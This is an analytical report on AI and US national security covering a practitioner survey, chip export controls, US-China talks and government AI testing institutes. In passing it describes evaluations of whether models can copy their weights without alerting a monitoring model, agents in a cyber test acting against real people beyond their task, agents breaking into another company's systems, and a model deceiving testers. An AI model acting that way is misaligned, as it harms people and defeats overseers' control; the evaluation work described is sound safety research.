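Respondents' leading military worry was that AI would make operational decisions move faster than human commanders could follow, and 62% put this in their top three. By average rank, lethal systems that act without human authorisation came next, followed by the loss of American technological superiority to an adversary's AI. Few respondents opposed military AI as such. Only 2% saw no significant opportunity in it, and 73% chose cyber defence as one of the biggest opportunities.

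IST also listed possible red lines and asked which ones respondents would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans, not AI, make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI does not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| AI does not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
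| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous operational escalation | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Safety organisations and this audience agree most easily on nuclear use, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a similar ban in July 2026. Support is much lower for conventional weapons. The American public may be stricter. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% of 1,976 adults surveyed in February 2026 said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The questions were worded differently, so the gap between 79% and the practitioners' 56% is only suggestive, but a safety organisation that wants a firm rule on autonomous weapons will probably meet more resistance from practitioners than from voters.

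The 42 people who answered the nuclear questions were wary of AI even in a supporting role. Half thought the risks of integrating current and near-term AI into nuclear command systems outweighed the benefits, while 21% took a positive view. Wrong or ambiguous recommendations from AI were among the top three risks for 62% of respondents. The same share included automation bias under time pressure, meaning the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. In their written comments, they feared a false warning in a crisis more than a deliberate attack.

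### Policy preferences and the lack of testing capacity

On the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, 38% of respondents chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. This slight tilt towards safety came from a group more interested in AI risk than most of their colleagues.

When asked separately which kind of AI the country should prioritise, only 10% of respondents chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. This fits with the view of FLI's Anthony Aguirre, who warns against combining these traits, but respondents who would prioritise other systems do not necessarily want general-purpose, highly autonomous ones banned.

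About 61% of respondents wanted the United States to pursue agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. Yet when they rated ways of reducing catastrophic risk, international coordination came last, with 44% giving it a high score. Model testing and evaluation came first on either of the figures IST reports, which are 79% in the summary of the policy results and 74% in the detailed findings. IST does not explain the discrepancy.

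Respondents doubted that the government could do this testing. In written answers about the biggest gap in the security community's understanding of AI, several described years of underinvestment in testing, no independent process for evaluating models and no reliable way to measure the most capable ones. They argued that, as a result, officials cannot check for themselves how an AI system behaves before relying on it in critical military work. Others linked this to a shortage of technical staff, which leaves officials dependent on the companies whose products they are judging. Cybersecurity Dive's report on the survey highlighted this dependence and the danger that companies could capture the policy process.

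Government testing institutes already exist, so the complaint is presumably about their capacity and reach. IST doesn't say how many respondents made it, and the open questions were optional. But the complaint is consistent with the fate of the Pentagon's Task Force Lima. It also weakens the argument that defence institutions make good partners for safety organisations because they have a culture of testing, since they may not yet have the means to test AI.

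### How far to trust the numbers

If IST had drawn its 111 respondents at random, an answer near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 111)). The same formula gives about 13 points for the 61% figure, which is based on 56 people, 15 for the groups of 42 and 20 for the group of 25. Even with random sampling, the true value for the 61% figure could be anywhere from 48% to 74%.

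IST did not select the respondents at random, and the formula does not account for the error this adds. More than 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI risks and opportunities as part of their jobs. IST acknowledges in its appendix on limitations that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue and care about the risks IST studies. Two-thirds of those invited did not complete the survey, and their views may well differ. The results do not include, for example, a colonel who runs a supply depot and rarely thinks about AI, or most of the officials a safety organisation would need to persuade.

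IST recruited practitioners through its own contacts, so those contacts determined who was in the sample. This was hard to avoid. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records the forecaster Bridget Williams saying at the launch event that her institute had long found this group very difficult to reach.

The appendix lists further weaknesses. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top. People interviewed in person may have given more respectable answers than they would have given alone. All the respondents were based in the United States. Circumstances also changed during the survey, for example when Anthropic launched its Claude Mythos 5 model in June. IST closed the survey days before OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging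 Face, another AI company, so respondents were probably less worried than they would be now.

The appendix does not mention FLI's role, although IST discloses it prominently elsewhere. FLI was a partner as well as the funder, and its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. When the project began, IST (2025) described it as reflecting FLI's commitment to "educating policymakers" about the security implications of human-level AI. FLI has also funded work on global risks at the Federation of American Scientists, as FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) acknowledges. None of this shows that FLI altered a result. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the forecasters' involvement is some protection, but funders can also influence a survey earlier, through the choice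 of questions.

Some accounts of the survey also misreported its findings. IST's press release reported that 33% of respondents expected a loss of control, but 33% was the median probability estimate. It also reported that 93% of the cybersecurity group favoured "mandatory regulations", but that 93% had endorsed some form of standard, and only 26% had chosen mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. A Russian news item, *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (2026), attributed the 93% figure to all 111 respondents, along with the 85% who wanted oversight before AI reached advanced cyber capabilities. Both figures come from a group of 42 people.

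### Misuse first, safety in the back seat

When respondents had to set priorities, they put misuse ahead of accidents and loss of control. Nearly nine in ten saw at least a 10% chance of losing control of AI within ten years, but only 39% put the surrender of human agency among their top three threats. This is not surprising, since security institutions exist to deal with adversaries. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes the same pattern in recent policy, where cyber threats and misuse get attention first because they fit existing security frameworks.

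AI specialists seem to spread their concern more widely. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a study of 272 of them, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three risks more often than any other category, but only 26.8% did so. The concentration of power followed at 23.5%. However, they chose from 24 categories of risk, which would scatter the votes in any case.

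The nuclear answers are an exception, because practitioners put accidents first in them. This supports Baum's 2018 advice to talk to officials about unintended harm. False alarms and commanders who cannot keep up with machines are already familiar military problems, and officials can worry about them without accepting a theory of superintelligence. Some respondents rejected human-level AI as a basis for policy and suspected companies of using the idea to attract investment. Better cybersecurity is another shared aim, since respondents linked weak defences to the theft of model weights and to loss of control.

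The survey responses also lend some support to Leung's fear that officials would treat a warning as a reason to compete. Respondents worried about losing America's technological lead. In their comments, some favoured winning the race with China, while others favoured negotiating limits, even if that meant giving up some American capability.

The phrase "safety takes a back seat" comes from a single respondent, who warned that without a clear risk assessment, and with political pressure to deregulate, safety would "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development. IST used it as the press release's title because it fits what the authors consider their main finding, that practitioners want guardrails but doubt institutions can deliver them. The survey provides decent evidence for this. Asked about gaps in the country's defences against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response and 48%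 chose legal and regulatory frameworks. Several respondents also said that no process existed for acting on a warning sign of lost control.

But many of the same people also want the military to adopt AI faster. In about a quarter of the comments on what holds adoption back, practitioners blamed slow procurement, and in some they blamed excessive caution. They think the government is too slow at both buying AI and controlling it. A safety organisation could appeal to nearly all of this audience by offering quicker and better testing, but it will lose part of it if it offers only reasons to wait.

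FLI seems to have understood this. At the launch, its national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, asked for help in getting AI cyber defences to water and power utilities, detailed talks with China, and more use of the executive branch's existing powers, but not for a ban on superintelligence. An official with no interest in loss of control could readily support the first request and might well accept the other two. IST has since brought industry, government and researchers together to discuss the results (Verma and Karlen, 2026, *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*).

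## Chip export controls and competition with China

Officials who want to beat China to advanced AI and officials who would rather negotiate limits can both support export controls on AI chips. The United States introduced the controls in October 2022 to stop China from buying the processors that companies use to train and run the most capable models. China hawks want the controls to preserve an American lead. Many safety researchers have supported them because a lead might give developers time to be careful, or because governments can track chips far more easily than software. Once the United States has a lead, these aims result in different decisions.

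### From the 2022 rules to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, wrote the original rules. They required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to China, and BIS would normally refuse one. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made weaker versions for China that stayed under the limits, and BIS tightened the limits a year after the original rules. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

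Trump's policy changed direction several times in 2025. In April his administration blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the tighter limits. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS attached in January 2026. For example, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and an independent tester in the United States had to check the chips.

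Beijing then became the main obstacle, because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors. By July, more Chinese buyers had American licences, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related chips there in the previous quarter. Trump never allowed the sale of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops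 selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The same week, BIS restricted Chinese companies' ability to get round the controls by renting time on advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Under a rule in force since 19 November, suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will give Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (roughly the power of 760 H200s), wherever the data centre is. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

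The rule could still change, as BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days from the start date to get a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) noted on 1 December. The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law letting it regulate remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

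### The part safety organisations played

The best-documented link between safety organisations and the 2022 controls is personnel. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the key work to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Chhabra coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council and is now head of national security policy at Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. According to Matheny, RAND's analyses also informed new export controls.

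This is good evidence that people from the network helped make the policy, but weak evidence that worries about AI safety caused it. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, citing competition with China. An official could have wanted the 2022 rules purely to slow China's military. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded much of the network described, though that did not prevent criticism in this case.

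Safety-minded supporters have given several reasons for controls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Buchanan has since described a narrower benefit. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* summarises his view as being that leadership in computing power "buys the U.S. time, not safety", and that even this advantage disappears without enough energy, enforcement and government adoption of AI.

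The case for controls is strongest if powerful AI arrives soon. The law and economics think tank ICLE points out that Amodei's argument depends on powerful AI arriving within two or three years, before China can build its own chip industry. The forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argued that if powerful AI was close, it was already too late for chip policy, and that if it was far off, countries would win by using AI well. After other safety researchers objected in the comments, the author conceded that export controls would probably matter.

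Chinese developers complain of chip shortages. At a debate covered by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that chip bans were the company's problem and money never had been. But a 2025 essay in Phenomenal World argued that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as contained it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also predicts that controls alone will fail to gain time, partly because of smuggling. These claims are compatible, since a shortage can slow Chinese companies now while giving them a reason to develop substitutes.

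### How much time a lead buys

A rival with one fifth of the leading AI developer's effective compute would take about seven months to reach the leader's present level, if the rival's effective compute grew 15-fold a year. Effective compute is the computing power a developer has multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use it. The 15-fold figure assumes 5-fold growth from hardware and spending and 3-fold from better algorithms. The time in years, *t*, satisfies 15^*t* = 5, so *t* = ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 1.61 / 2.71 ≈ 0.6.

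This assumes that the rival grows at the same rate as the leader, has equally good algorithms and doesn't steal the leader's model. It also assumes that effective compute alone determines what a model can do. The growth rates are illustrative, and the answer changes a good deal with the inputs.

| Assumption | Calculation | Rival's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rival has one fifth of the compute | ln 5 / ln 15 | 7 months |
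| Rival has one third | ln 3 / ln 15 | 5 months |
| Rival has half | ln 2 / ln 15 | 3 months |
| Rival has one fifth, and its algorithms are a year behind | ln (5 × 3) / ln 15 | 12 months |
| Rival has one fifth, and algorithms improve 30-fold a year for both | ln 5 / ln 150 | 4 months |
| Rival has one fifth, and only algorithms improve, 3-fold a year | ln 5 / ln 3 | 18 months |

If H200 sales raised a Chinese developer's computing power from a fifth of the leader's to a third, the leader's advantage would shrink by about two months. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the hardware gap, so even a much larger gap adds relatively little time. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, puts the American total for 2026 at about 6.89 million chips and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, counted in units of Nvidia's B300. Those ratios, 43 to 1 and 111 to 1, would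 give a delay of 17 to 21 months. But they leave out the chips that Chinese companies already own, import, smuggle or rent, and many companies share the American total, so the gap between any two leading developers is probably far smaller.

The calculation also shows that faster progress shortens the lead. If AI systems start to improve algorithms quickly, as in the 30-fold case, the lead is four months instead of seven, just when the leader would most want time to check its models. Theft of a model could end the lead at once, though ICLE notes that China would still need advanced chips to run the copy at scale.

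Controls give the leader more time if they also slow the rival's growth. If the rival's hardware grows 3-fold a year instead of 5-fold, its effective compute grows 9-fold a year, and after two years the gap widens from 5-fold to about 14-fold. If the leader then stopped completely, the rival would need about 14 months to catch up (ln 13.9 / ln 9 ≈ 1.2 years).

### What to do with the lead

An American developer might be seven months ahead of its Chinese rival when its newest model deceives its testers. Someone who wants to preserve the lead would fix whatever made the model unreliable for American users and keep training, because every month of delay helps China. Someone who supported controls to gain time would want the developer to slow down now, because otherwise the lead would not make development any more cautious. The developer could stop for up to seven months before the rival drew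 level, or work at half speed for about fourteen.

Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to reconcile these aims in *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead on safety and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt this would work. The plan assumes that China would neither start a war to stop the United States nor refuse American terms, and that Washington would care enough about safety to slow down. They note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, and cites the danger of falling behind when arguing against regulation.

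Competition among American companies is another problem. The seven months separate the leading American company from China, but another American company may be only weeks behind. No developer can safely use the national lead to slow down unless its domestic competitors slow down too, which would probably require a law or a government-enforced agreement. Export controls provide neither, so a safety organisation that supports them to gain time also needs a domestic policy for using that time.

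Researchers who want to govern AI through hardware have a different priority, which is knowing where chips are and, ideally, how they are being used. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. Some proposals go further. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* describes mechanisms that could let a third party monitor a chip's use or shut it down remotely, and criticises them as an extension of the existing controls. Chinese buyers would have a reason to avoid chips that the US government could switch off.

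Denying China all chips may be counterproductive for monitoring AI development, because China could end up with chips from its own factories, which foreign inspectors cannot count. David Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. He was thinking of American market dominance, but someone who wanted to monitor AI development could reach the same conclusion. They might even prefer that Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, since a data centre's owner can identify its customers and cut them off. A China hawk would welcome the November rule against unlicensed renting, while an advocate of hardware governance would want BIS to license some renting in exchange for monitoring.

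### Does talk of a race create one?

Some researchers think the usual argument for controls is itself dangerous. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race is risky even before anyone is racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) describes the worry that people who believe they are in a race treat ethical precautions as obstacles and other research groups as opponents. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, and Rendall and colleagues quote his view that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

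Chinese policy partly supports his view. Transformer's article, whose author has written a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that China's main AI strategy is mostly about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It also reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a related argument, that the real race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States.

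Supporters of controls can reply that competition exists whatever researchers call it. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of building AGI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has also tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Outsiders can't easily check Beijing's intentions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* observes that scholars must infer them from public messages and changes to rules.

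The critics are probably right that China has not organised itself to race for superintelligence. But this weakens their warning that talking about a race will cause one, because American companies and officials have talked this way since 2017 and, by the critics' own account, China still isn't racing. The export controls may provoke China more than the talk does. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American restrictions lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made.

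Talk of an AI race with China has more clearly harmed safety efforts inside the United States. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, warned that the bill would let China take the lead. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening of Trump's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. When safety advocates cite the Chinese threat to win support for export controls, they strengthen an argument that others use against safety rules.

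### A lead held by democracies

Amodei accepts that there is a competition and wants democracies to win it. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed an "entente", an idea he credited to a draft from RAND. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly and keep key chips from its rivals. It would then offer other countries the economic benefits of AI if they adopted liberal democracy, while holding a superior military in reserve. The strongest argument for it is that powerful AI could help a dictatorship keep power indefinitely, and democracies would not prevent that by slowing down if the dictatorship kept developing AI.

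Rendall and colleagues consider the fear of permanent totalitarian rule reasonable, but point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. A rival that believed it was about to lose permanently might risk war, especially if the leading side's AI had visibly begun to improve itself. And if people cannot control the system, it makes little difference which country built it. The coalition would depend on solving alignment quickly while trying to stay ahead.

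*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same authors, rejects the idea that democracies must reach AGI first and denies that the race has begun. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024), a post on a safety forum, makes a sharper objection. It expects military competition to produce secret models trained to do things safety teams try to prevent, such as writing cyberweapons. Public researchers would not know about these models, but their published methods for controlling AI would help to build them. This is speculation, and the post gives no evidence that such models exist, though secrecy would make any evidence hard to find.

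The coalition's lead could serve safety as well as security if its members agreed in advance which test results would make them pause, and could verify each other's compliance. Without such an agreement, the entente looks much like an ordinary arms race in which one side includes more countries.

### Talking to China

Safety researchers have also tried to reduce the need for a lead over China by talking directly to Chinese experts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists from China and the West since October 2023. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. These meetings don't bind any government, but participants can discuss dangers without appearing to make concessions, and governments can later use the wording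 they agree on.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compiled public statements by experts in the United States and China and found a shared understanding of some concrete safety and security problems. But the Chinese discussion of safety also covered political content, such as text that might "incite the subversion of state power", so the two sides can both call for "safety" and want quite different controls. The experts quoted also did not necessarily make policy.

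Americans who take part in discussions with Chinese scientists about AI can face political criticism. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill in spring 2026 and called for more cooperation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Within about a week, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

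The Biden administration held official talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration announced its own talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, in September 2026, after Xi visited Washington. The administration calls AI "super intelligence", so the name does not mean that the talks are only about machines that outperform people. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

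In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the United States and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Safety organisations have long asked for both.

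It is less clear whether the dialogue has met. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a meeting that Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. But neither government put the military agreement in a written statement, and by the start of December there was no public report of a separate session of the dialogue.

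The new export rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. In its announcement, BIS (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so Bessent's department was restricting China's access to computing power while preparing to discuss AI safety with it. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips. China's commerce ministry had already promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The rule need not end the talks, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms control while competing far more bitterly than this. But it gives Chinese officials more reason to suspect that American safety proposals are another way of holding China back.

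## Government testing institutes move from safety to security

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, and in 2025 each government dropped "safety" from its institute's name. The British institute continued most of its earlier work, including research on loss of control. The American one received a new remit that did not mention loss of control, and it has since stopped publishing its research. Both work with defence and intelligence agencies, partly because those agencies hold secrets that the testers need. The AI Now researchers Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the kind of test these institutes run is displacing stricter methods the military already had.

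### Britain renames its institute

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which began work in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit at which Vance declined to talk about AI safety. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers also hoped that public confidence in AI would speed its adoption and so help the economy. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of its models in public services.

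The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and lost any responsibility for bias and freedom of speech. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said his department would deal with bias through other programmes. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed.

The press release presented a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, as part of the change. In his letter, Kyle described the two bodies as already working closely together. They worked on "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning skills that help legitimate researchers and could also help someone make a weapon. Kyle did not give the institute the job of deciding whether the armed forces can rely on a model, which is quite different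 from studying what that model could teach a weapon maker.

Khlaaf (2025), responding for the AI Now Institute, feared that the government institute would end up doing that job anyway. She took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence, and warned that superficial checks could give these systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluators that had no partnerships with industry. Kyle describes a narrower link to defence than the one she feared. Her point about independence is harder to answer, because the institute gets access to the most advanced models through partnerships with the companies that make them, as the trade body techUK (2025) noted that May. A company that disliked the institute's findings could presumably cooperate less.

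### What the institute has done on loss of control

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its publications mostly support this. Before it was renamed, the AI Security Institute tested leading models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, for their ability to act as agents, and for the strength of their safeguards. After the renaming, its *Our Research Agenda* listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Of these, the government had announced only criminal misuse as new.

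The autonomous systems team studies whether models could get round human controls, and whether they tend to try. Its researchers first map the ways control could fail, then divide each dangerous ability into smaller ones and write tasks to measure those. For example, they built 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the system must copy out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without alerting another language model that is monitoring for this.

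This work has since grown. The AI Security Institute advertised for researchers in separate control and alignment teams. It now lists both subjects among its research areas and is putting more than £15 million into grants. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on loss of control, which includes results on simplified versions of self-replication and AI research. In May 2026 the institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

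The AI Security Institute has also had a loss-of-control accident. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering how it designed them. No adversary caused the accident, so on the stricter definitions it was a failure of safety rather than security, but staff fixed the problem largely with security measures and with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

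The institute's most prominent warning came in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent on 29 November. They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the institute believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though he repeated its caveat that this remained "highly uncertain". He now wants the G20 countries to sign an agreement on AI in 2027, with human control as one of its principles.

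In 2018 Leung doubted that a careful warning about AI would stay intact as it passed up a security hierarchy. This warning reached the prime minister with its caveat attached. But it had few levels to pass through, because Burnham had moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in July, as part of the reorganisation described in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The warning also came from specialists the government had hired to study the subject, whereas Leung was thinking of outsiders trying to persuade defence and intelligence officials, which is harder.

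These publications are strong evidence that the institute kept working on loss of control after it changed its name. They don't show how it divides its staff and money, and the institute withholds some of its methods and objectives because they are sensitive.

### The American centre's narrower remit

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It started with about $10 million and signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

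The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the voluntary agreements with companies and the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. It told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American models with those of adversaries, and look for backdoors in foreign models. Lutnick complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards".

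| Subject | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI, as announced in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Included | Included, as "demonstrable risks" |
| Loss of control | Included, with its own teams | Not mentioned |
| Crime | New team with the Home Office | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | Tests models from any source | Assesses adversaries' models and any foreign influence through them |
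| Bias | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Work abroad | Shares findings and develops common standards | Also opposes "burdensome" foreign regulation |

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, speaking for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, saw the emphasis shift from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language on standards somewhat contradictory.

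Both views have some merit. Testing for misuse did continue. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that testers from the British and American institutes found weaknesses in the filters on Anthropic's models, which the company then fixed. But the word "demonstrable" gave CAISI a reason to leave out loss of control, which in June 2025 was mostly a prediction. The Commerce Department applied the word somewhat unevenly, because it included biosecurity on the list even though nobody had demonstrated a biological attack that depended on AI either. Officials seem to have been more willing to act on a prediction when it involved a human enemy, much like the practitioners in IST's survey.

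The American centre's work is now difficult to check. By November 2026 the administration had renamed the centre again, and it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) noted that its budget is about an eighth of the British institute's.

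### Why weapons tests need security agencies

An AI company can't hire experts to check its model's answers about nuclear weapons the way it can hire doctors to check medical advice. Judging whether an answer would help someone build a bomb requires detailed knowledge of how bombs work, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. A tester without clearance might pass a dangerous answer because it looked like textbook physics, or block a harmless one because it mentioned plutonium. A weapons scientist at a government laboratory could tell the dangerous answer from the harmless one, but could not always explain the difference to the company without revealing secrets.

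Much of the science behind chemical and biological weapons is in open journals. Security agencies can tell testers at which steps past weapons programmes failed and what particular groups are trying to do now. A test focused on those steps would be more useful than a general biology exam, but publishing it would show attackers where to look for help. This is presumably why the AI Security Institute left the details of its dual-use science work out of its research agenda. CAISI's remit covered only unclassified evaluations, and the National Security Agency uses its own classified benchmarks.

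### How Anthropic and the nuclear agency built a filter

The best-documented example of such a partnership is a filter for nuclear weapons queries. Anthropic developed it with the US Department of Energy's laboratories and the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the nuclear stockpile. The work began in April 2024, and Anthropic announced the filter on 21 August 2025. The filter is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) compares it to an email spam filter.

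For a year, NNSA staff tested Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment for dangerous nuclear answers. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier.

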